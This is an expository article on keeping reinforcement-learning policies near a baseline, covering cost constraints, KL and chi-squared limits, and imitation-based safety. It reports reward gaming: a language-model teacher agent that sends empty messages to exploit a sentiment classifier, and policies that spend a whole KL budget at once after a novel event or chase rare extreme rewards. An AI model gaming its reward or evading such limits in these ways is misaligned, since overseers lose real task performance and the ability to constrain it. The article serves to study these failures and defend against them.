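# Keeping a learned policy close to a baseline policy: distance constraints and learned cost models in safe reinforcement learning

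## Background: baseline policies, costs and two ways to restrain learning

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment, such as a simulated robot or a road network. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more frequent. A person has to write the reward and nearly always leaves something out. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car rewarded for a short travel time. A human driver with the same goal would still obey traffic rules and avoid endangering passers-by, but this reward gives the agent no reason to do either.

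One remedy is to keep the agent close to an existing policy that already behaves tolerably. Another is to train a model to predict which actions break a rule, then limit how much rule-breaking the agent may do. The two share most of their mathematics, although they look quite different in practice.

### States, actions and rewards

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat to introduce the vocabulary. The state is the room temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. A policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. The thermostat's policy might turn the heater on with probability 1 below 70°F and with probability 0 otherwise. For a language model, the state is usually the user's prompt and the action is the whole reply.

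An agent collects rewards over many steps, and the usual objective adds them up with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its face value. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away is worth about 37% of an immediate one. Discounting expresses a preference for sooner over later, and, as OpenAI's *Part 1* of an online course on the subject points out, it also keeps an endless sum finite. Since chance may enter both the policy and the environment, the objective is an average over everything that could happen, the expected return:

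J_R(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ]

Here π is the policy, s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, and R is the reward.

To improve a policy, an algorithm must evaluate individual actions. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s onward under the current policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better action a is than the policy's average choice in that state. Large problems have too many states to tabulate these quantities, so algorithms train a second model, the critic, to predict the return. The algorithm then updates the policy to make actions with a positive advantage more likely.

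### Costs and the price of a violation

The formal name for this set-up is a Markov decision process; "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second signal, the cost function C(s, a), which is high when an action breaks a safety rule. Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, state the task as maximising J_R(π) subject to

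J_C(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t C(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ h_C

where h_C is the cost limit, the largest expected total cost that the designer will accept. If every violation costs 1, J_C is a discounted count of expected violations. With γ = 0.99, a policy that breaks the rule at one step in a hundred, indefinitely, has a J_C of exactly 1.

The limit applies to an average, so a policy can satisfy it and still crash occasionally. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every step. One of their examples is a robot arm's torque limit, since exceeding it even once can ruin the hardware.

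Why keep cost apart from reward at all? A designer could subtract some multiple of the cost from the reward and carry on as before. The trouble is choosing the multiple. Too small, and the agent breaks the rule whenever doing so pays; too large, and it may avoid the task altogether. A Lagrange multiplier, written λ, turns that choice over to the training process. The agent maximises the penalised reward R − λC, and after each round the algorithm updates the multiplier:

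λ ← λ + α (J_C(π) − h_C), with λ never below zero

where α is a step size. While the policy exceeds the limit, λ rises and violations become more expensive. When the policy has slack, λ falls. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the multiplier as a "price": a high final λ means that the agent gives up a lot of reward to bring the cost down. According to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), methods of this kind dominate safe reinforcement learning where the agent learns without a model of its environment.

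The same problem can also be described using the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so a small problem with known dynamics becomes a linear program that standard software can solve exactly. Kushwaha and colleagues credit Eitan Altman's 1999 work with proving that a finite problem has an optimal policy that does not change over time, though it may have to randomise between actions.

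### Measuring departure from a baseline

A baseline policy, π_B, is an existing policy that the learner stays near. Yang and colleagues list demonstrations, a teacher and a previous task as possible sources. For language models, it is most often the model before reinforcement learning. Papers also call it the reference, base or prior policy.

Staying near requires a number for how different two probability distributions are, a divergence. The most common is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

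KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_x P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each outcome is under P than under Q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and on a finite set of outcomes it is infinite if P gives any probability to an outcome that has none under Q. Swapping P and Q generally changes the result, so KL is not a distance in the strict sense, although practitioners often call it one. When P is the learned policy and Q is the baseline, actions that the learner takes often and the baseline almost never takes contribute most to the divergence.

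The usual way to apply it is a penalty. The learner maximises expected reward minus β times the divergence from the baseline, where the weight β sets how tight the leash is. For a single decision this problem has an exact solution:

π(a) = π_B(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_B(b) · exp(r(b)/β) over all actions b, and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves this using little more than the fact that KL is never negative. The argument is short enough to give here. Call the policy in the formula π, and let q be any other candidate. Taking logarithms of the formula gives r(a) = β log( π(a)/π_B(a) ) + β log Z. Substitute that into the candidate's score and the terms in π_B cancel:

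E_q[r] − β KL(q ‖ π_B) = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ π)

The first term on the right does not depend on q. The second is at most zero, and is zero only when q equals π, so π is the unique best policy. Dymetman traces the result to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and says that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

Because the formula multiplies baseline probabilities, an action with zero probability under the baseline keeps zero probability whatever its reward. The odds between any two actions change by a factor of exp(difference in reward / β), so when β is small, modest differences in reward can outweigh a large gap in baseline probability. The formula doesn't include cost, so a KL penalty discourages harmful actions only to the extent that they were rare in the baseline and don't earn too much reward.

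### One constraint, two sources for the signal

Yang and colleagues put the divergence into the same form as the cost. At each state they compute D(s), the KL divergence between the learned policy's action probabilities and the baseline's, and then require

J_D(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t D(s_t) ] ≤ h_D

This is the cost constraint with D in place of C, and h_D is the distance limit. As with costs, the divergence has its own value function and advantage, which the SPACE training algorithm uses alongside those for reward and cost. A Lagrange multiplier can also enforce this constraint, and it serves as the weight β. Fixing β and fixing h_D both set the same trade-off, but with a fixed limit the weight has to adjust during training.

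The two methods get their per-step number from different sources. For the distance limit, the number can be calculated directly because both policies are available. With language models, Lambert's recipe is to sample a reply from the model in training, look up the log-probability of each of its tokens (word fragments) under both models, and subtract. This requires no labels, and the result is exact apart from sampling noise.

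A learned cost model has to predict the cost. Anwar and colleagues train a neural network on demonstrations by an agent that obeys the unknown rule. The network's output is meant to be near 1 for permitted state-action pairs and near 0 for forbidden ones. The cost is one minus that output, and a Lagrange multiplier is used to keep it low. In their example, an agent can reach its goal over either of two bridges. In the real world, a lion sits on the lower, quicker bridge, but the simulator doesn't include it. The expert takes the longer route. Since the reward alone cannot explain that choice, training assigns a high cost to the lower bridge.

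A distance limit with the expert as baseline would probably keep the agent off the lower bridge as well, but it would also tie the agent to everything else the expert does, including habits that have nothing to do with lions. A cost model can in principle identify the one thing to avoid and leave the agent otherwise free. However, it requires extra training, which Yang and colleagues call a "computational burden", and its predictions may be wrong.

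### A worked example with three actions

Suppose an agent makes a single decision among three actions, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The baseline policy takes them with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, respectively. The third action is harmful and has a cost of 1, while the other two have a cost of 0. The table shows the baseline and the policies that result from three kinds of restraint.

| Restraint | First action | Second action | Third action (harmful) | Expected reward | KL from baseline (nats) |
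|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the baseline itself | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0 |
| KL penalty, weight 0.5 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Correct cost model, limit 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 2.37 |
| Cost model that misses the third action, limit 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 4.61 |

The second row follows from the formula. Dividing the rewards by 0.5 gives 0, 2 and 4, whose exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 54.6. Multiplying these by the baseline probabilities gives 0.90, 0.665 and 0.546. Dividing each product by their sum, 2.11, gives the policy, which raises the probability of harm from 1% to 26%.

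A heavier penalty slowly lowers the probability of the harmful action. The probability is still 6% at a weight of 1 and 2.5% at a weight of 2, where expected reward has fallen to 0.19. No finite weight brings the probability back to 1%, because the formula always raises the probability of the action with the highest reward.

The figure of 0.92 nats also doesn't show whether the policy has become more harmful. A policy with probabilities 0.35, 0.64 and 0.01 is equally far from the baseline, but its rate of harm is unchanged. The example is unfavorable to the KL penalty because the harmful action is the most profitable. If the third action had a reward of 0, the same penalty would lower its probability slightly, to 0.6%. But safety rules exist mostly to prevent profitable shortcuts, such as the lion's bridge.

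With a correct cost model, the agent earns more reward than under the KL penalty and causes less harm, at the limit of 1%. It also ends up more than twice as far from the baseline. The multiplier λ settles around 1, where the third action's penalised reward, 2 − λ, equals the second action's reward of 1.

Getting there is less smooth than the table suggests. Suppose λ starts at 0, the step size is 0.1, and the agent picks the single best action after each update. The agent takes the harmful action for the first eleven rounds, while λ rises by 0.099 a round to 1.089. It then switches to the second action, and λ falls by 0.001 a round until it drops below 1 and the agent takes the harmful action for one round. From then on, the agent does harm in one round out of every hundred. The long-run average is exactly the 0.01 that the limit allows, but the policy in any given round is either entirely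 safe or entirely harmful.

Real training has the same tendency. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) liken the standard update to a controller that reacts only to accumulated past error, and they trace violations during training to the resulting overshoot and oscillation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller to damp the oscillation.

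In the last row, the cost model predicts 0 for all three actions. The predicted cost never exceeds the limit, so λ stays at zero and the agent puts all its probability on the harmful action. Under the KL penalty, that action would have reached only 26%, even if nobody had identified it as harmful. The training logs would look excellent, with the highest reward in the table and a predicted cost of zero.

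## Choosing the baseline policy and deciding what it can be trusted for

A learned policy kept near a baseline inherits the baseline's faults and can make them much worse, as the three-action example showed. So a designer has to ask what the baseline is good for, how well its action probabilities are known, and what it does in situations nobody has recorded.

### Safe, competent, both or neither

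A policy that keeps a robot standing still is safe, but a learner that stays close to it will never do its job. A policy trained only for lap times is competent but may well hit people. Staying close to that policy lets the learner improve quickly but preserves the dangerous habits, so the designer also needs a cost limit. Human demonstrators usually fall somewhere in between, like the human driver who supplies one of the baselines for SPACE.

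If the baseline is uniformly random, the KL penalty becomes a bonus for acting randomly, which Soft Actor-Critic uses to encourage exploration. The formula is the same as for any other baseline, but here it has nothing to do with safety.

It helps to state exactly what one trusts a baseline to do. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) assumes only that the demonstrators avoid the particular outcomes the designer fears. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) cites several theoretical papers that assume far more. In these, the agent starts out knowing a fully safe policy, which is a demanding assumption outside a simulator.

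The designer also needs the baseline's action probabilities. If the baseline is a language model, the designer can compute them exactly, but the model is itself an imitation of the people who wrote its training text, and its distance from those people is unknown. If the baseline is a human driver or robot operator, the designer has only recordings and must train an imitator. The standard method is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. Researchers working on safe policy improvement, which aims to guarantee that a new policy does no worse than the old one, face the same difficulty when they have to estimate the old policy from data.

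### Clones with too little spread

The simplest clone is a table of how often the demonstrator took each action in each state. Suppose the demonstrator takes some action 5% of the time in a certain state, and the recordings contain ten visits to that state. There is about a 60% chance that the action never appears in those visits. If it doesn't appear, the clone gives it probability zero, and under any finite KL limit the learned policy can never take it in that state.

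*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves that such gaps can limit what later reinforcement learning achieves. It constructs small problems in which a clone trained on fewer than 1/(20ε) demonstrations has at least a 50% chance of ruling out every policy that comes within ε of the demonstrator's performance. When that happens, reinforcement learning restricted to the clone's actions can't come that close either, however long it runs.

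For robots, whose actions are continuous, the clone usually outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve over actions for each state. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found that the variance of a neural-network clone fell almost to zero away from the demonstrated paths in a simulated task where a robot hand opens a door. Ideally, the variance would have grown there, because the mean is a guess in states far from the demonstrations. Training had fitted the network to the demonstrations without constraining it elsewhere.

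A small variance makes disagreement very expensive. For two bell curves with the same variance σ² and means μ and μ_B, the divergence is

KL = (μ − μ_B)² / (2σ²)

Suppose the learner's mean differs from the baseline's by 0.5. The penalty is 0.5 nats when the baseline's variance is 0.25, 12.5 nats when it is 0.01, and 125 nats when it is 0.001. The gradient, which the training algorithm uses to set how far to move the policy, also grows in proportion to 1/σ². The pull towards the baseline is therefore strongest where the baseline has the least data to support it, because its variance is smallest there.

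To check that variance was the cause, Rudner and colleagues took a baseline whose mean actions reached 60% of the best achievable performance and lowered only its variance, from 0.01 to 0.001. As the variance shrank, penalties and gradients exploded, and the learner's returns stagnated or collapsed. Even smaller variances caused arithmetic overflow.

The repair that worked was a Gaussian process, a model that predicts from similarity to stored examples and whose variance rises again away from them. Setting a minimum variance stops the penalty from blowing up but still pulls the learner towards a bad mean, and the neural baselines in these experiments already had a minimum of about 0.01. Averaging an ensemble of several networks did not fully prevent the collapse. In one comparison on the door task, every baseline had the same mean actions, which alone succeeded about 80% of the time. Learners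 with neural variance estimates reached at most 20% success and later got worse, while the learner with the Gaussian process reached nearly 100%. The Gaussian process slowed training modestly with 1,000 data points, from 12 to 16 seconds per epoch on a simulated running robot, but an epoch took 47 seconds with 15,000 points.

Wagenmaker and colleagues also widen the baseline where data are scarce. In the table version, they add one to each action's count, so that with n(s) visits to a state and A available actions the estimate becomes

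(n(s, a) + 1) / (n(s) + A)

and they mix this with the ordinary clone. For real robots they train an ensemble on resampled demonstrations, measure how much its members disagree at each demonstrated state, and add noise of that size to the recorded actions before cloning them. (They consult the ensemble only at demonstrated states, so the failure that Rudner and colleagues saw far from the data matters less.)

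On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, the widened baseline initially succeeded about as often as the ordinary clone, 23.5% of the time against 22.2%. When a critic trained on 2,000 trial runs picked the best of several actions sampled from each policy, success rose to 63.4% with the widened baseline and 36.3% with the ordinary one. On a real robot arm, with ten demonstrations of putting corn in a pot and 100 trial runs, the same procedure succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts with the widened baseline and 5 of 20 with the ordinary one.

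Both papers measure task success but not accidents. A wider baseline lets the learner find both useful and harmful actions that the demonstrator never showed. In a state with three possible actions, one of which the demonstrator would never choose, the add-one estimate gives that action a probability of 1/13 after ten visits. A learner that always takes it has a KL divergence from the baseline of ln 13, or 2.6 nats, in that state. After 1,000 visits the divergence is 6.9 nats. In a state that the demonstrator never visited it is only 1.1 nats, however many demonstrations there are of other states. The divergence from the demonstrator's true policy would be infinite.

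### Distance from an imitation and distance from the original

Cohen and colleagues start from this gap. The demonstrator's policy is τ (for trusted), the imitation is β, and the learned policy is π. The designer wants KL(π ‖ τ) to be small. Cloning keeps KL(τ ‖ β) small, because it raises the probability that β gives to the demonstrator's actions, and the distance limit keeps KL(π ‖ β) small. If KL obeyed the triangle inequality, as ordinary distances do, π would then have to be close to τ. It doesn't, so KL(π ‖ τ) can still be large.

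The counterexample uses coin flips. The trusted coin τ never lands heads. Its imitation β lands heads 1% of the time, which is a high rate if heads stands for a catastrophe, and the learned policy π copies β exactly. Then KL(π ‖ β) is zero and KL(τ ‖ β) is about 0.01 nats, but KL(π ‖ τ) is infinite because π sometimes produces heads and τ never does.

A good imitator should presumably shrink that 1% as data accumulate, but Cohen and colleagues' main theorem gives a discouraging result for even the best imitator that theory offers. This imitator, Solomonoff induction, is a weighted mixture of every computer program that could be predicting the demonstrator. A program of n bits starts with weight 2^−n, so simple explanations start with more weight, and programs gain or lose weight according to how well they predict. Suppose an event E happens that has never occurred in the agent's history.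 Then some policy earns nearly the maximum reward from that point on while staying within a fixed, often small, KL of the imitator.

1. Take any program in the mixture and write a variant that behaves identically until E happens, then searches for a policy with nearly maximal reward and follows it.
2. The variant is a program too, so it is already in the mixture. It is longer than the original by at most Δ bits, the length needed to describe E, the reward, a target for the search and some fixed machinery. It therefore starts with at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight.
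3. Before E, the original and the variant make the same predictions. No demonstration can separate them, so the ratio of their weights never changes.
4. Summing over all programs, at least a 2^−Δ share of the mixture predicts reward-seeking behaviour once E has happened. The imitator therefore gives any course of action at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it, and the KL between them is at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats.

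If Δ came to 30 bits, for example, 21 nats would be enough for the rest of the agent's life. The bound doesn't depend on how long that life is, how well the demonstrators behaved or how many demonstrations there were. More data help only because simple events stop being unprecedented once they have happened. This happens very slowly, because even a late event can have a short description, such as "it is now step one billion". Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The agent can also follow the baseline without using any of its allowance, wait for a suitable event and use it all then.

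The result may not carry over to real systems, because Solomonoff induction can't be computed and a real network can't represent every possible program. The theorem also shows only that such a policy exists, and training might never find it. One term in Δ, the description of the search target, depends on the agent's history and is hard to estimate. The conclusion is alarming only if nearly maximal reward is bad, which Cohen and colleagues argue is likely for a capable agent with an imperfect reward. Still, the result weakens the hope that making the imitator more careful and having it consider more hypotheses would solve the problem.

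### A teacher who stops talking

Cohen and colleagues also tested for the effect in a language model. They used Mixtral-8x7B, an open model trained only to predict text, to play a student in a written conversation. Their agent played the teacher, with the same Mixtral model as its baseline. A separate classifier scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

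The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per episode. Before each token, its network set how much of the remaining budget to use, then blended its own output with Mixtral's probabilities so that the KL divergence matched that amount. Cohen and colleagues had first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but couldn't find a good setting. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the penalty had little effect, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all.

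With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages as the teacher. The student then sent empty replies, which the classifier scored as neutral (0.5). The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the episode. With 10 nats, it used most of its budget to keep the conversation empty but didn't fully succeed.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It rated the budget-20 agent better than the untrained base model in 11.3% of comparisons and the budget-10 agent better in 15.3%. Between the two trained agents, it rated the one with the larger budget better 17.7% of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, but choosing a conversation over an empty transcript doesn't require subtle judgment.

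A policy within 10 nats of the baseline can do with certainty only what the baseline would do at least once in about 22,000 (e^10) episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from the human writers than from Mixtral, as in the coin example. But they are guessing about the training data, not measuring it. The experiment also leaves part of the theory untested, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its being the best policy. It does show that a fairly tight limit on distance from a real imitator still allowed a simple, unhelpful policy, and that ordinary training found it.

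### Why the total matters more than the average per token

The silent teacher used up most of the budget on its first empty messages, which were unlikely under Mixtral. After several of them, the transcript looked like one in which nobody speaks, so Mixtral began to predict more silence, and further empty messages used almost none of the budget.

An average per token hides this. Cohen and colleagues retrained their agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average. The share of empty messages stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, whereas it should have fallen if the average were what mattered. They advise people who fine-tune language models to think about the total.

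The KL over a whole episode is the expected sum of the KLs at each step. A budget on that total limits how rare an event under the baseline the learned policy can make certain. An average of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over 1,000 tokens, which is enough to guarantee something that the baseline would do once in 485 million episodes. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) recommends bounds on whole paths when learning from recorded data, because likelihood ratios for single steps compound as the horizon grows.

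Discounting can also hide a departure from the baseline. The limit in SPACE applies to a discounted total, so it constrains late departures much less than early ones. With γ = 0.99, a departure of 20 nats at step 500 counts as only 0.13 nats when measured from the start.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A clone can be too narrow away from its data, which severely limits the learner, or too wide, which leaves room for harmful actions. Cohen and colleagues propose that the clone should decline to choose an action in such cases. They use a "pessimistic" imitator from earlier work by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda. It keeps the best-supported models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns.

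Suppose two models remain. One predicts that a driver will brake with probability 0.9 and swerve with probability 0.1. The other assigns 0.7 to braking, 0.3 to sounding the horn and 0 to swerving. The pessimistic imitator assigns 0.7 to braking and 0 to the other two actions. With the remaining probability of 0.3, it asks a human what to do. An equal-weight average would have assigned 0.05 to swerving, which a learner could then amplify.

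If the true demonstrator τ is among the models kept, the imitator never gives an action more probability than τ does, so KL(π ‖ imitator) is at least KL(π ‖ τ). A policy that stays within a KL budget against the imitator therefore stays within the same budget against the demonstrator. The coin example showed that an ordinary imitator can't guarantee this. By keeping enough models, the designer can make the probability that τ is among them as close to 1 as desired. The cubes of the request probabilities have a finite sum over all time, so requests for help become rarer, though there can still be infinitely many.

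Nobody knows how to run this at scale. The exact version requires weighing an intractable number of models, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse substituting a small ensemble when catastrophe is possible, because it might leave out the one model that matters. They report no experiments for this half of the paper.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses a similar idea in a method that can be run in practice. The method draws an output from one of several models and usually accepts it only if enough of the others would also be likely to produce it. After R failed attempts, it abstains. If the designer assumes that s of the models are safe, without knowing which, the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models.

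Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures. Picking a source at random would return a tainted image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one attempt to zero with four. The tainted source was unrealistically easy to catch, however, because it assigned probability one to its own output. Long text is harder for the method because two harmless language models may share so little probability on any particular passage that it nearly always abstains. Consensus sampling also filters finished outputs, and Kalai and colleagues did not use it as a baseline for reinforcement learning.

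Other recent work still relies on a human mentor but has no KL limit. In Plaut and colleagues' method, the agent consults the mentor whenever its state is too unlike those it has already asked about. They prove that the agent's shortfall in reward relative to the mentor and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than the number of steps, even when some mistakes are irreversible. The method requires a reliable measure of similarity between states, and progress can be extremely slow. The bound on the shortfall grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) for T steps and an n-dimensional state, so with ten dimensions, halving the bound on the average shortfall per step would take about four million times as many steps.

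*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) makes the agent itself avoid novelty. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long period of high rewards, trying something new can gain the agent little and, under its prior, could lose it a lot. When its predicted value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. If L is large enough, the agent never triggers an event with a sufficiently short description unless a mentor has triggered it first. The required L doubles with each extra bit of description, and the bound on how often the mentor must step in for safety grows in proportion to L. Like the pessimistic imitator, the agent is not computable.

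It also can't tell good novelty from bad, so it won't achieve a result that no mentor could. Readers raised the same objection to the 2024 paper in a LessWrong discussion, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. One wrote that the plan works until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another pointed out that people can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even when they would never have taken the steps towards it. Cohen and colleagues concede much of this and claim only a route to "decently-superhuman" performance that is not catastrophic.

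## Choosing how to measure distance from the baseline

To define distance from the baseline, the designer chooses a formula and what to compare with it. The formula can compare the two policies' action probabilities in each state, or their occupancy measures, which also reflect how often each policy reaches each state. Both choices affect how much more common a rare accident can become.

### How far a limit lets a rare event grow

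The main alternatives to KL are the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(P ‖ Q) = Σ_x (P(x) − Q(x))² / Q(x)

and the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event.

Suppose a bad event has probability p under the baseline and q under the learned policy. To find the largest q that a KL limit allows, sort the outcomes into those where the event happens and those where it doesn't. The divergence then splits exactly:

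KL = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) + remainder

The remainder measures how the policies differ inside each group. It is never negative, so a KL limit also caps the sum of the first two terms. The learner reaches the maximum q by multiplying the probability of every outcome in the bad group by the same factor. This maximum has no simple formula, but we can find it by trial and error. With p = 1% and a limit of 0.5 nats, q = 22% gives 0.68 − 0.19 = 0.49, so the maximum is just above 22%.

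The chi-squared ceiling comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Let I(x) be 1 if outcome x includes the event and 0 otherwise. The differences π(x) − π_B(x) sum to zero, so subtracting the constant p from I(x) changes nothing:

q − p = Σ_x (I(x) − p)(π(x) − π_B(x)) ≤ √(p(1 − p)) · √χ²

The last step follows from multiplying the first factor by √π_B(x), dividing the second by it, and applying the inequality. The ceiling is p + √(p(1 − p)χ²).

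| Probability under the baseline | Ceiling at KL 0.5 | Ceiling at chi-squared 0.5 | Ceiling at total variation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 8% | 6% |
| One in a million | 5% | 0.07% | 5% |
| One in a trillion | 2.2% | 0.00007% | 5% |

A limit of 0.5 isn't equally strict in KL and chi-squared, so the columns need to be compared with care. Loosening the chi-squared limit to 4.5 lets the 1% event reach 22%, as under KL, but the one-in-a-million event can still reach only 0.21%, compared with 5% under KL. Chi-squared restricts very rare events much more because the maximum probability it allows shrinks with the square root of the baseline probability p, while the maximum under KL shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/ln(1/p). Under total variation, the permitted increase doesn't depend on p.

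The same inequality holds for any quantity with a finite variance, including rewards and costs. If the chi-squared divergence is at most D, the quantity's average can change by at most √D times its standard deviation under the baseline.

### Total variation rewards only the best-paid action

Cohen and colleagues prove that total variation is a bad choice even when the baseline perfectly copies a trustworthy person. If the best policy within a total-variation limit makes an action more likely than the baseline does, then no other action leads to a higher expected reward.

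The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best policy within the limit gives a second-best action more probability than the baseline does. Moving a small amount of that excess to the best action brings the policy closer to the baseline on the second-best action by that amount, and takes it further away on the best action by no more than that, so the limit still holds. But expected reward has gone up, so the policy wasn't the best one after all. The best policy therefore raises the probability of only the highest-reward action, which is a serious flaw if the designer adopted the limit because maximal reward is dangerous.

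The three-action example from the background section shows the difference. Its rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and its baseline probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. For each measure, the table gives the policy closest to the baseline among those with an expected reward of 0.83.

| Measure of distance | First action | Second action | Third action (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.539 | 0.090 | 0.371 |
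| KL | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 |
| Chi-squared | 0.293 | 0.581 | 0.126 |

Under total variation, all the extra probability goes to the harmful action. Chi-squared replaces the exponential in the KL formula with a factor that is only linear in the reward,

π(a) = π_B(a) · (1 + (r(a) − r̄)/(2β))

where r̄ is the baseline's average reward and β is the penalty weight. (If the formula gives a negative number for some action, the policy drops that action and rescales the rest.) Chi-squared therefore halves the harm for the same reward, but the harmful action is still about 13 times as likely as it was under the baseline.

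### When extreme rewards are not rare enough

KL has a related weakness when a few outcomes have enormous rewards. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the reward that the agent sees as the sum of true utility and an error. They prove that if the baseline's reward distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, a policy can have an average reward as high as you like and a KL from the baseline as small as you like. If the error is heavy-tailed but utility is light-tailed, such policies end up no more useful than the baseline, because nearly all the extra reward is error.

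The policy in the proof behaves normally almost all the time and occasionally seeks an extreme outcome. Suppose the baseline's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, so rewards above 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to 1% adds about 15 to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the baseline. Raising the probability of rewards above a million to one in 100,000 also adds about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. With a light tail, such as e^(−t), adding about 10 to the average reward requires a divergence of about 10 nats, however high the threshold.

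A chi-squared limit would rule out both heavy-tailed policies, whose chi-squared divergences are about 100,000 and 100 million. Such a limit caps the gain whenever the reward has finite variance under the baseline, by the inequality above. If the variance is infinite, the limit does not cap the gain, because the same trick still works.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models produce heavy-tailed scores. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with a model based on Pythia 1.4B, and 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling 7B-alpha. Both sets of scores looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling scored unusually highly. Using the best one 1% of the time would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the baseline and raised the average reward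 by less than 0.03.

That is reassuring about these two models, but both are small and old, and the search covered a tiny part of the space. Light tails aren't enough on their own either. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty raises true utility without bound if utility and error are both light-tailed, but the proof also requires utility to be unbounded and the error to be independent of it. They think independence fails in practice, which would explain why Leo Gao and colleagues had earlier found that too much optimisation lowered true quality. A bounded reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, avoids the heavy-tail problem but can still be wrong.

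### Small changes in action, large changes in state

In tasks with many steps, researchers usually measure the distance between two policies by comparing their action probabilities in each state and averaging the results. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* for comparing occupancy measures instead, because small changes in action can add up over many steps.

Suppose a patient starts healthy, and at each step the baseline has a 1% chance of an error that makes the patient permanently ill. The learned policy raises this chance to 2%. With a discount factor of 0.99, the share of discounted time that the patient spends ill rises from 50% to 66%. The average divergence between the two policies' action probabilities is 0.0013 nats per step, but the divergence between their state distributions is 0.057 nats, more than 40 times as large.

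Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove a general result about f-divergences, a family that includes KL, chi-squared and total variation. For any penalty that is a fixed increasing function of the average per-step f-divergence between action probabilities, there is an environment in which some policy improves the penalised objective but does worse than the baseline on the true reward.

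It helps to sum the divergence instead of averaging it, because the discounted sum of action-level KLs, which SPACE limits, is never smaller than the KL between occupancy measures. A limit on the sum therefore also limits the KL between occupancy measures. In the example, the sum is 0.13 nats. However, the sum also counts differences that cancel out, such as when a driver wanders slightly within the lane and always returns to the middle.

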